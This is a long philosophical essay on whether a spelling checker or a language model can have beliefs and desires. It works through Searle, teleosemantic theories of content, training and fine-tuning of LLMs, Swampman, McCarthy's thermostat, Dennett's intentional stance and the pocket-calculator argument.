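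Because the theory starts from experience, it has to explain what Ruth believes when she is asleep, and its defenders disagree about this. Horgan and Tienson hold that unconscious states get their content from their connections with conscious ones, which clearly distinguishes Ruth from her laptop. Kriegel says that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would assign to it. On this view, the content of Ruth's sleeping belief is derived, and an ideal interpreter might assign some content to the checker's list as well. Mendelovici denies that dormant beliefs have genuine intentionality. On her view, the sleeping Ruth and the closed laptop are alike in this respect and differ only in what happens when Ruth wakes up.

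The main objection to the theory is that experience seems to contain too little to supply all the content of thoughts. Ruth may feel only a small jolt of wrongness when she notices "recieve", and she might feel much the same jolt at "seperate". Defenders answer that the experience also includes a feeling of grasping *what* is wrong. Critics doubt that there is any such feeling beyond the words and images that go through her mind. If they are right, something other than experience must determine at least part of what she thinks.

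### Could the lookup become conscious?

Even if the Connection Principle is true, it doesn't determine which things could become conscious. To conclude that the spelling checker has no beliefs or desires, Searle also needs the claim that its states could not become conscious, and this doesn't follow from the principle.

Searle also can't show that a laptop isn't conscious by pointing to what it is made of, since he accepts that a silicon machine with the right powers could be conscious. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he called the brain processes that cause consciousness "still largely unknown", and nobody can check a laptop for powers that haven't been identified. The Chinese room argument doesn't show it either, because a machine that runs a program might be conscious for some reason other than the program.

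The lack of ordinary evidence is a better reason to doubt that a spelling checker is conscious. As Nagel explains Searle's view, we think other people and animals are conscious because they behave as we do and have similar sense organs and nervous systems. A program that underlines strings provides neither kind of evidence. Searle was impatient with anyone who asked how we know that doorknobs aren't conscious. His impatience seems reasonable for a program that looks words up in a list, though it rests on a lack of evidence for consciousness, not a proof that consciousness is impossible.

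Even a conscious laptop would not necessarily have beliefs about spelling, because Searle applies his test to each state separately. Ruth is conscious, but her myelin is still not a mental state. The failed lookup would be a belief that "recieve" is misspelled only if it could cause a conscious thought about the misspelling. A conscious laptop might feel warm when its processor was busy but be no more aware of the word list than Ruth is of her nerve fibres.

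## Whether function or training can give a program's states content

Searle uses consciousness to explain how a state can be about one thing and not another. Several philosophers think functions can explain this instead. Just as a heart has the function of pumping blood, a state of a brain or a machine might have the function of carrying information about something, and perhaps that function makes the state about that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys these theories, also called teleosemantic theories. Most of them define a thing's function by its history, as whatever earlier things of its kind did that led natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, to preserve them.

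The red mark under "Searle" is a good test for these theories, because the mark is wrong if it means "misspelled" and right if it means "not on the list".

### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

On the simplest theory of content, a state stands for whatever causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. She has made a mistake, but the theory implies that she hasn't. Since a small fox can cause her state, the state must mean "a cat or a small fox", and so it is correct. Every apparent mistake adds something to what the state means in the same way.

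The same thing happens with the checker. "Recieve", "Searle" and "quintessential" can all cause a red mark, so on the simple theory the mark means something like "a misspelling, an unlisted surname or an unlisted rare word" and is never wrong.

Philosophers often treat the ability to be wrong as a test of representation. Dark clouds usually come before rain, but if no rain falls, the clouds haven't made a mistake. A belief that it will rain is false if it stays dry, and a state that no weather could make false wouldn't be a belief about the weather. The American philosopher Fred Dretske, whom Egan quotes in *How to think about mental content*, stressed this "capacity to get things wrong".

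Functions allow for error because a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin, even if it can't secrete any. Similarly, a state could have the function of carrying information about cats yet sometimes occur when there is only a fox.

But we can't use this test to decide which reading of the red mark is right, because both readings allow for error, though they differ about which marks are errors. If a memory fault garbled a comparison and the program underlined "letters", which is on the list, the mark would be false even if it meant "not on the list".

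### What the lookup has the function of indicating

Dretske starts from a relation he calls indication. A state R indicates a condition C if C holds and the probability of C given R is one, assuming certain background conditions. A state therefore can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold. To allow for error, Dretske says that a state *represents* what it has the *function* of indicating.

In a working laptop, a failed lookup indicates that the string isn't on the list. It indicates a misspelling only if the list contains every correct word, and no real list does. Still, the failed lookup could represent the string as misspelled, since a state can have a function that it performs imperfectly.

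Dretske found a similar problem in nature. Some ocean bacteria that avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-free mud. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen. But we could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly. Detecting the field was useful because it led the bacteria to the mud, so selection favoured magnets that indicated both the field's direction and where there was no oxygen.

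The checker detects misspellings only by means of its list, much as the bacteria find the mud only by means of the field. When it marks "Searle", nothing in the comparisons it makes determines whether it has wrongly reported a misspelling or correctly reported an unlisted string. The mark is a mistake because the designers built the checker to find misspellings. If a dictionary editor ran the same program to find words that the next edition should include, the mark would be right. The mark's content is therefore derived from the purposes of the people who design or use the program.

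Dretske proposed that a creature has definite representations only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. There would then be no fixed set of nearby signs, such as a magnetic field, that its state could represent instead. Critics dispute whether this solves the problem, and the proposal seems to imply that inborn perceptual systems can't misrepresent anything. Dretske appears to have dropped it later as a general requirement. The simple checker wouldn't meet it, because it can't learn any sign of a misspelling except absence from the list.

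### Who uses the red mark

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, pays more attention to how other parts of a system use a state. In her theory, every representation has a producer and one or more consumers, which selection or learning has designed to work together. A thing's proper function is what it is supposed to do because of the selection, learning or design that produced it. The content of a belief-like representation is the condition it must correspond to for its consumer to perform its proper function in the "Normal" way, which is how earlier consumers performed it when doing so helped their kind survive or spread.

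One of her examples is a beaver that slaps its tail on the water, which makes nearby beavers dive for cover. The dive protects them only if there is danger, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. A splash somewhere else would mean danger there. Similarly, moving a spelling checker's red line from one word to the next changes which word the line is about.

On Millikan's theory, the meaning of the red line depends on which consumer we consider. One part of the program responds to a failed lookup by drawing a line. It does this properly whether or not "Searle" is a real name, so this part alone favours "not on the list". Ruth also uses the line, and she benefits when it falls under a misspelling. Companies kept making checkers because this happened often enough, which favours "misspelled". The gaps in the list don't matter, because Millikan doesn't require a representation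 to guarantee what it represents.

Other philosophers who appeal to functions would answer differently. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are often flies. On Millikan's theory, the state that triggers the snap means "frog food", because only food helped the frog's ancestors. Karen Neander argues that it means roughly "something small, dark and moving", because the frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value and so can't have been selected for detecting it. The checker's lookup can't detect misspelling, only whether a string is on the list, so her reasoning would favour "not on the list" if the checker had evolved. Unlike the frog, the checker has designers, who can say what they want the red line for.

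Even if the line means "misspelled", the checker doesn't thereby have a belief, since Millikan's theory gives content to maps and spoken sentences too.

David Papineau's version of the theory begins with desire. For him, a desire's content is the effect that made natural selection or learning favour the desire. The red line has the function of getting the word corrected because designers and writers want correct spelling, so this function doesn't show that the line amounts to a desire for correct spelling. An alarm clock has the function of getting people out of bed for a similar reason, and it doesn't want them to get up.

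### Detectors and thinkers

A theory that explains original intentionality by functions would be circular if those functions depended on what people intend. Dretske therefore distinguishes natural functions from those that people assign. Engineers gave the fuel gauge its function of indicating how much petrol is in the tank. The frog's visual system has its function because of what such systems did for earlier frogs, and nobody had to intend it. The simple checker's function, like the fuel gauge's, was assigned by people.

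In *Machines and the mental* (1985), a lecture to the American Philosophical Association, Dretske gives another reason for separating people from machines. Beckermann discusses the lecture in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (1989). Dretske describes a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana in someone's luggage. Something in the dog's brain is a sign of marijuana and causes the wagging, but Dretske says "it isn't this content that wags the tail". If he smelled marijuana and wagged his finger, it would be because his inner state meant that marijuana was present. He concludes that he has thoughts about marijuana, while the dog only detects it.

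Dretske uses a doorbell to show how meaning can affect behaviour. The ringing means that someone is at the door because the two regularly go together. Experiencing this correlation changes how a person responds to the sound, so the correlation that gives the sound its meaning also helps to explain what she does.

For the checker, the relevant correlation is between failed lookups and misspellings. This correlation helps explain why a failed lookup produces a red line, but only because a programmer knew about it and wrote the code accordingly. So Dretske can agree with Searle that the checker believes nothing, without appealing to consciousness. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) makes the related point that symbols must have relevance for the thing that manipulates them. It makes no difference to the checker whether "Searle" is a name.

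Beckermann objects that the reasoning in the doorbell example would also apply to dogs. Suppose a dog called Hasso hears a bell whenever his full bowl is in the kitchen and learns to run there. By Dretske's reasoning, the bell's meaning explains why Hasso runs. Beckermann doubts that it does, even in this case. If Hasso's owner starts ringing the bell only when it rains, the bell's meaning changes, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. Beckermann says the explanation depends on the meaning that the dog or person associates with the sign.

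He is right that the bell's *present* meaning doesn't make Hasso run. But the past correlation between the bell and food explains why Hasso associates them, and Dretske can appeal to that. By 1988, Dretske held that a state needs conditioning or some other kind of learning to have content that explains behaviour. On that view, a trained dog could have such states, and there seems to be no reason why a machine that learned in the same way could not.

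Suppose a checker records what writers do after each red line and uses these records to decide what to mark. Ruth is writing about philosophers, and she rejects nearly every line under a capitalised word in the middle of a sentence. After a while the program stops marking such words, including "Searle". A correlation in the program's own history has changed what a failed lookup does. This is closer to learning about the doorbell than adding "Searle" to the list at Ruth's request would be.

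Dretske's theory leaves open whether this machine's states have functions of their own. Ruth's rejections count as failures only because a programmer decided they should, which is a difficulty for Dretske. Searle would ask whether any of the machine's states could become conscious.

### Does training select for content?

The same difficulty arises on a much larger scale for a checker built on a language model. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to reduce a score called the loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) endorses the argument that this training is a form of selection through learning. If so, it gives the model's internal states functions, and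 those states can be wrong.

But pre-training may select for the wrong thing. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that pre-training favours probable continuations of a text, whether or not they are true or sensible. Suppose that 3% of the writers in the training text spell "receive" as "recieve". The model's loss is lowest if it gives "recieve" a 3% probability wherever a writer means "receive", and nothing in the training labels that spelling a mistake. A correctly spelled name such as "Searle" may also get a low probability because it is rare. If a checker marks it for that reason, the mark is right if it means "improbable here" and wrong if it means "misspelled". Pre-training seems to favour the first meaning.

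In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can represent the world. They set two conditions. A state must carry information about something, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and selection must have favoured the state because carrying that information helped the system persist or reproduce. They think text satisfies the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone can sometimes satisfy the second. For example, models that learn only to predict moves in a board game can develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because this helps with prediction. A model might similarly come to track misspellings, because a writer who has just misspelled one word is more likely to misspell another.

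Their main argument concerns fine-tuning, further training that adjusts a model to standards such as accuracy. Suppose that editors label thousands of words as correct or misspelled, and the training favours whatever internal states help the model match those labels. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* also distinguishes fine-tuning from pre-training, on the grounds that fine-tuning tends to select against false or incoherent outputs *because* they are false or incoherent.

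*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) disagrees, arguing that after pre-training a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe, not towards the world. If editors who have never heard of Searle label his name misspelled, training will make the checker more likely to mark it. The algorithm adjusts the model in the same way whether a label is true or false. By contrast, a frog that swallows a pellet gets no food from it, whatever anyone believes about it.

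This objection seems strong for a single mistaken label but weaker for spelling in general. Correct spelling depends on what people accept, so a model that tracked their settled practice would also track correct spelling. The editors' ignorance of one surname isn't a settled practice, and they would presumably change the label if someone showed them Searle's books.

### The trainer's purpose

In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post about their paper, Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from an ordinary automatic controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune both, and people judge whether they succeed.

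A state's content isn't derived just because people did the selecting. Shepherds bred and trained sheepdogs for their own purposes, but a sheepdog's perception of a sheep doesn't depend on how the shepherd interprets it. If training gives a program's state its function, later users can't change that function by agreement, because it depends on what the past training favoured.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that people's purposes fix the content of a model's internal states, even if the model was trained. ("Etiological" functions are those that come from a thing's history.) A system's deployment function, in the paper's terms, is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict words. The function of a part of the system is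 whatever that part does to help the system perform its deployment function.

Another philosopher, Hurshman, argued in 2024 that the parts of opaque neural networks lack intended functions because the engineers don't know what the parts do. The 2026 paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea. The paper concludes that the minerals had the function of forming the plates. On this view, a part of a neural network can have the function of detecting misspellings even if no engineer has identified it.

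Suppose a company sells a checker whose training consistently favoured marking "Searle" because the editors had labelled it misspelled. If training fixes the content, the state that produces the mark may mean "the editors would reject this", which is correct. If the company's purpose fixes the content, the state means "misspelled", which is incorrect. The 2026 paper argues for purpose because researchers who study a model's internals usually want to know how its parts help or hinder the tasks people now use it for. That is a good reason to call the mark an error, but someone who wants to know why the checker keeps making this error still has to look at the training.

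*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly appeals to design intention to argue that a chatbot's *outputs* can have meaning and be true or false. Someone could accept this and still think that training gives the chatbot's internal states content of their own. But if people's purposes fix the content of the internal states too, that content is derived, and premise 1 of Searle's argument still rules out belief. Only the view that training fixes the content of internal states allows a machine to have content that doesn't depend on how people use it.

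Even states with this content might not be beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having states with content doesn't entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. They add that a model's states may not match human concepts. A state that leads the checker to underline a word in red might stand for some mixture of rarity, odd letter patterns and signs of a careless writer. In that case, even if the checker believed something, it would be inaccurate to say it believes *that the word is misspelled*.

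### The accidental duplicate

The standard objection to explaining content by history comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987. By chance, a collision of particles produces Swampman, an exact physical replica of Davidson. Swampman talks as Davidson would, but he is not a product of evolution, learning or design. If functions depend on history, his brain states have no functions, so on the standard teleosemantic theories he has no beliefs or desires. Many people find this very hard to accept. If a replica of Ruth appeared at her desk and changed "recieve" to "receive", it would seem natural to say that the replica believed the word was misspelled.

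Some defenders of these theories reply that our intuitions mislead us. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye is the result of selection, so we automatically assume that Swampman's eyes have a function. Millikan and Neander also compare content to water. In 1700, people could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, though such water is impossible. Similarly, they argue, we may be able to imagine Swampman having beliefs even though he can't have them. Papineau suggests instead that Swampman might have beliefs, but that this doesn't matter because the theory only concerns what beliefs are in the actual world. Critics answer that if beliefs could exist without a history of selection, such a history can't be what belief consists in.

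Consciousness makes the problem harder. Many philosophers would expect Swampman, as a physical replica of Davidson, to have the same experiences as Davidson. If he does, then when he looks at a red line, it seems to him that something is red, and this looks like a state with content. Dretske avoids this conclusion by denying that physical replicas must have the same experiences. Neander and Papineau say that a being could be conscious without any states with genuine content.

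Other philosophers reject the historical definition of function. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes could have functions immediately. This definition has critics, and it would be hard to apply to a spelling checker, which has no biological fitness.

The duplicate raises a more limited problem for computers. When a company copies a trained model to another machine, it does so deliberately, so the copy's states can inherit their functions from the original. But suppose someone sets a new network's connection strengths at random and they happen to match those of a trained checker exactly. The two networks would mark the same words by the same internal steps, but if only training gives states content, the untrained network's states have none. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026)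 argues that a system without an evolutionary past can acquire content by learning from feedback and developing stable patterns of success and failure. On that view, the random network could acquire content later, but its states would have none when it marked its first word.

The theory of deployment functions avoids this problem, because the random network's states get their functions as soon as someone uses it to check spelling. But the theory can't give functions to the states of Ruth's replica, because nobody designed her or put her to use. If the replica has beliefs as soon as she appears, they must depend on what she is like at that moment. Searle would appeal to what her brain could make conscious, but her states also play the same part in her reasoning and behaviour as Ruth's do in hers.

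## Whether playing the right role is enough for belief and desire

The replica of Ruth has no past, but it would deal with "recieve" exactly as she does. It would notice the word, infer that "recieved" must be wrong too, and correct both unless it had some reason to leave them. Many philosophers accept dispositional accounts, on which believing that the word is misspelled is just being disposed to act, talk and reason as if it were. On functional accounts, a belief is an inner state that plays a certain role: perception and reasoning produce it, and it combines with desires and other beliefs to produce action. Neither kind of account, in its usual form, requires a state to have a particular history or to be able to become conscious. If one of them is right, the spelling checker believes that "recieve" is misspelled as long as something in it plays the right role.

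### Three beliefs and a goal

The computer scientist John McCarthy, whose claim about thermostats Searle attacked in 1980, set a low standard for playing that role. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that saying a machine believes or wants something is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it.

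Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's story of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that the temperature was fine. McCarthy's paper describes a thermostat that turns the heating off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on at a degree below, and changes nothing in between. He assigns one belief to each of these states and gives the thermostat the goal that the room should be OK. He doesn't think it has any opinion about the weather, or even about whether the heating is on. Nor does it understand the concept of "too cold", since those words belong to our language.

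He admitted that nobody needs to mention beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people. But he saw a modest benefit in doing so, because the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, however they measure temperature. He also found it natural to talk this way when his own heating went wrong and the upstairs rooms got too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck.

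If a memory fault changed the word "receive" to "receave" in a spelling checker's stored list, a technician might say that the checker thinks "receive" is wrong, and then look for the faulty entry. McCarthy gives this as a reason for ascribing beliefs even to a program whose code we know completely, because we can diagnose a fault as a false belief and then find out how the machine stores it. In this case, though, the technician would look in the same place if she said only that the entry for "receive" is wrong.

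McCarthy didn't want to define belief by behaviour alone, because one mental state can prevent another from showing. For example, someone might think you are stupid but be too polite to say so. He proposed judging a whole set of beliefs and goals together instead. The set should include obvious consequences of its members, change sensibly as information comes in, be fairly consistent, and make the machine's behaviour look like a rational way of reaching its goals. It should also contain no more beliefs than are needed to explain the machine's behaviour, so a stone would have no beliefs.

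He compared this to solving a cryptogram. A solver can't prove that her solution is the only one, but unless the message is very short, she will almost never find another that makes sense. The spelling checker's behaviour is like a very short message, because we can say it believes that "recieve" is misspelled or that "recieve" is not on the list, and either belief would explain the red line.

Searle thought McCarthy's view refuted itself. In 1980 he wrote that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this must be false. This wouldn't have persuaded McCarthy, who denied that thermostats lack beliefs. Searle had a better point when he asked what it would take for a thermostat to have a real belief. People's beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational, and it is hard to make sense of a thermostat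 that is dogmatic about the temperature. McCarthy refused on principle to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". He wanted to ascribe such qualities one at a time, because machines have few of them and different machines have different ones. This policy makes sense for qualities that can occur separately, but it remains to be shown that belief can occur without the abilities that usually go with it.

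### Dennett's three stances

Dennett connects belief with prediction more directly than McCarthy does. jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the Alignment Forum, summarises his three ways of predicting what something will do:

- From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of nature and facts about what the thing is made of. This is how we would predict the path of a rock sliding down a slope.
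- From the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do. People use computers this way without knowing anything about their circuits.
- From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly.

To decide what an agent believes, we first assume it believes every truth that its experience has made available and that is relevant to its interests. Suppose two people are in a pub where a football match is on television. If only one of them cares about football, we expect only her to know the score.

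In *True Believers*, Dennett describes two opposing views of belief. On one view, whether a person has a certain belief is an objective fact about what is inside her, like whether she has a certain virus. On the other, it is a matter of interpretation, like whether she has style or talent. Dennett combines the two. He thinks it is an objective fact that people have beliefs, but that we can detect this fact only by using the intentional stance and seeing how well it predicts their behavior.

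### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains how something can be objective yet visible only from a certain point of view. Dennett prints six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The program that made them printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produced five black bars. It then changed some dots at random, more in some pictures than in others.

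We could describe any of these pictures by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). If only a few dots have changed, it is much shorter to say "ten black, ten white, and so on" and then list the exceptions, such as dots 57 and 88. If so many have changed that the bars have vanished, listing the exceptions takes more space than the rule saves. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so a pattern can exist before anyone notices it.

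A description can also be useful when it leaves out exceptions. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what the next dot will be. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown uses a complicated pattern, which takes more work but makes him wrong less often. Both can get rich, and each can reasonably prefer his own method.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule patiently can predict everything that will happen. Some arrangements of cells work as a computer that could play chess. One calculation puts the size of a self-reproducing machine with a computer inside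 it at about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Someone who recognised a chess player in such a grid could ignore the cells, work out the best move, and predict that the program would make it. She could do this in her head, though her prediction might be wrong, because the program might play badly.

Dennett thinks we save as much work when we predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that she will duck, because she sees it coming and doesn't want it to hit her. Trying to predict this by tracing the light from the brick to her eyes and the signals through her nerves would be hopeless.

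### Predicting the red marks

We can describe a spelling checker in two ways. We can say that it marks any word that isn't on its list, or that it wants the text to be spelled correctly and marks the words it believes are wrong.

| What the writer types | Prediction from the list | Prediction from "it wants correct spelling" | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "recieve" | Mark | Mark | Mark |
| "form" for "from" | No mark | Mark | No mark |
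| "Searle" | Mark | No mark | Mark |

Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs makes these failures clearer. In "a letter form my aunt", the other words show that "form" is a mistake, and the program has processed all of them. A rational agent that cared about spelling ought to notice the mistake. Such failures are not rare, because many spelling errors produce real words.

Suppose a letter of 1,000 words contains ten misspellings, three of which happen to be real words, and two correctly spelled names that aren't on the list. The checker marks nine words. Recording "mark" or "no mark" for every word takes 1,000 bits. It takes about ten bits to pick out one word in a thousand, so listing the nine marked words takes about 90. "It marks misspellings" has five exceptions, which take about 50 bits. "It marks what isn't on the list" has none. (These figures leave out the few words needed to state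 each rule, and assume that the reader has the letter, the list and a good knowledge of spelling.)

By Dennett's test, "it marks misspellings" describes a real but noisy pattern. It is also the more convenient description for Ruth, who hasn't memorised the list. She is like Jones, and an engineer with a copy of the list is like Brown. But Ruth needs only the design stance to use this pattern. She has to know what the program is designed to do and that it does it imperfectly. Taking the intentional stance and saying that the checker *wants* correct spelling adds no successful predictions.

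Someone might defend the intentional description by saying that the checker wants correct spelling but believes a word is correct if and only if it is on the list. This predicts every mark, but only because it includes the rule about the list, which predicts the same marks without the belief or the desire. By contrast, when Ruth proofreads drug names with a pharmacist's dictionary, her beliefs predict both which names she will underline and that she will stop trusting the dictionary if someone has torn pages out of it.

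A sentence in Dennett's article shows the difference. He misspells most of its words on purpose, wonders what a copy editor will make of it, and explains that he wants the errors to stay. A list-based checker would mark "monescrupt" but pass "hive" and "fur", which he wrote for "have" and "for". A sensible copy editor would leave all of them alone. We can predict what the checker will do from its list alone, but to predict what the copy editor will do, we need to know what she thinks Dennett wants.

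### A difference of degree or of kind

Although taking the intentional stance gains us nothing here, Dennett doesn't conclude that the checker and Ruth differ in kind. He imagines improving a thermostat a little at a time. The simplest thermostat has so little to do with rooms that we could connect its control mechanism to other equipment and use it to regulate the amount of water in a tank. As we give it more ways of sensing and heating the house, its states fit fewer situations, until only one interpretation of them makes sense. He thinks there is no "magic moment" at which the machine starts really representing the world, and that we are further along the same scale.

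The spelling checker is near the thermostat's end of the range. If a warehouse replaced the word list with a list of part numbers, the program would mark unlisted part numbers just as it now marks unlisted words. If someone gave Ruth a page of part numbers to proofread for spelling, she would ask why.

Searle thinks that no added ability would give a machine beliefs unless it also became capable of consciousness. He can accept successful prediction as evidence that something has beliefs, but he thinks that having them is a further fact. Dennett, who also denies that anyone has original intentionality, thinks there is no further fact to discover once we know how well the intentional stance works for something and how much we would lose without it.

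Suppose Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. The two theories mostly agree and are equally successful over the years, but they sometimes make different predictions. When Ella orders the lobster instead of the steak, one of the two men is wrong, and he treats his error as noise. Dennett accepts that, on his view, there may be no deeper fact about which theory describes her real beliefs, even when they disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. Many people will find this hard to believe. If Ruth leaves "recieve" uncorrected, and one friend thinks she overlooked it while another thinks she left it as a joke, it seems that at most one of them is right. Dennett can reply that further evidence usually settles such questions, and that he only denies that it always must.

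*Really Real Patterns* (2022) suggests that it is unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to the reality of beliefs, and offers a stricter test. If a physical system really has a pattern, a short program should be able to translate the system's states into that pattern. This test would exclude the wall that Searle said was running WordStar, because we would have to label the wall's states one by one. It wouldn't by itself exclude the spelling checker, because "treat a failed lookup as a belief that the word is misspelled" is a very short translation. But the state it labels a belief doesn't behave much like one.

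### A test by direction of fit

Michael Smith explains direction of fit by proposing that beliefs tend to give way to contrary perception, while desires persist and dispose the person to change the world. This suggests a more specific test for the checker, which is whether any of its states behave in these ways.

A program that only marks words has a state that adjusts to the text, as a belief should. When a user types "recieve", the lookup fails. When the user changes it to "receive", the program runs the lookup again and it succeeds. It's harder to find anything like a desire, because the program changes the text only indirectly, when the user sees the red line and makes the correction.

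A program that corrects words automatically seems to have one state that plays the role of belief and another that plays the role of desire. The result of its word-list lookup changes to match the text, and its instruction to replace unlisted words stays in force until the text contains none. If playing these roles is enough, the program believes that "recieve" is unlisted and wants every word to be on the list. Even then, it doesn't want correct spelling, since it may replace a rare surname and will leave "form" alone where the writer meant "from".

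But this version of the test is far too weak. In a toilet cistern, a float rises and falls with the water, and a valve lets more water in until the float reaches a certain height. The float's position adjusts to the world, while the valve adjusts the world to match a fixed height. Hardly anyone would say that the cistern believes it is half empty and wants to be full.

Smith was distinguishing beliefs from desires in people, who we already know have both, not trying to find out which things have minds. His definition also mentions perception, so a cistern or a spelling checker would meet it only if it could perceive something. Kissine objects more generally to definitions of this type, arguing that we can't use what *would* happen to a state to tell beliefs from desires unless we have already settled whether the state is satisfied. To use the test on the checker, we must first assume that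 its states have content and decide what that content is.

Whether a spelling checker's word list plays the role of a desire or of beliefs depends on what we take it to be about. The list stays the same when the text doesn't match it, so it looks like a desire about the text. But we could also regard it as a set of beliefs about English. Those beliefs would be very resistant to evidence, since the program keeps them however often writers use a word that isn't on the list.

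### Stronger conditions

The cistern example suggests that a belief or desire needs more than a single cause and a single effect. Philosophers have proposed several further conditions, and the two simple programs meet none of them.

| Condition | Program that marks | Program that corrects |
|---|---|---|
| A state that adjusts to the text | Yes | Yes |
| A state that persists and changes the text | Only through the user | Yes |
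| Drawing inferences | No | No |
| Combining with other beliefs and desires | No | No |
| Trying other means when one fails | No | No |
| Learning from reward | No | No |

**Inference.** If Ruth learns that "glorp" is a real word, she will assume that its plural is "glorps". But if she adds "glorp" to a plain word list, the checker will still mark "glorps" as an error. Some programs store rules for endings and would accept both words, which is a small step towards inference. But Ruth can infer that the person who told her about "glorp" knows more about the subject than she does, and that an older dictionary may not include the word. McCarthy's first condition was that a set of beliefs should contain obvious consequences of its members, and he conceded that his thermostat does no reasoning.

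What Ruth does about a misspelling depends on what else she believes and wants. She corrects it in a business letter, leaves it in a child's story, and may say nothing about it if the writer is easily hurt. The marking program does the same thing every time a lookup fails. A user can turn off checking for words in capitals, but the program doesn't weigh this setting against anything.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers an animal that finds food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all these actions and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it captures what the actions have in common, which a description of its mechanisms would miss. Bennett calls this the unity condition.

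A failed lookup explains all the checker's red lines, so talk of belief and desire has nothing left to unify. The program that corrects words is no better in this respect. If the document is locked and it can't replace "recieve", it won't send the writer a message instead. McCarthy noticed the same limitation in his heating system. It couldn't shut the stuck valve, but it didn't know this and did nothing to get round it. The people in the house turned off the whole system, let both floors cool, and then warmed them up together. McCarthy thought a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them.

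**Reward.** Some philosophers, including Timothy Schroeder, think a state is a desire because of its role in learning. On this theory, an animal wants food if representing that it has got food strengthens the tendencies that led to getting it. A plain spelling checker doesn't learn this way, since it works the same whether Ruth accepts its marks or ignores them. A program that records her responses and adjusts its marks to them is a better candidate. But if it wants anything, it wants her to accept its marks. If she regularly accepted bad ones, it would learn to make more of them, so the theory wouldn't show that it wants correct spelling.

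None of these conditions mentions consciousness. Someone who rejects Searle's fourth premise can therefore still agree with him that the list-based checker has no beliefs or desires, on the ground that nothing in it plays enough of the role of either. Unlike Searle, she would have to reconsider if a program met the conditions.

### Does a pocket calculator think?

McCarthy would ask why a machine needs all these other abilities in order to have one mental quality. The philosopher Larry Hauser turned that question into an argument at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in 1991, and the computer scientist William Rapaport replied to him. Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, published the whole exchange. Hauser calls his calculator Cal and argues:

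1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore, Cal thinks.

Most people accept both premises and reject the conclusion. Hauser considers four ways to avoid it. One is to say that real calculation must be conscious. He replies that nobody can check whether anyone or anything else is conscious, so anyone who applied this standard consistently would have to doubt whether other people think. This reply is too quick, because other people resemble us in ways that a calculator doesn't. Another is to say that machines do only what we tell them. Hauser doubts that we could prove our own freedom without relying on introspection, and Rapaport adds that calculators can surprise us. On many of them, pressing the multiplication key and then repeatedly pressing "=" raises a number to higher and higher powers, which the manual often doesn't mention.

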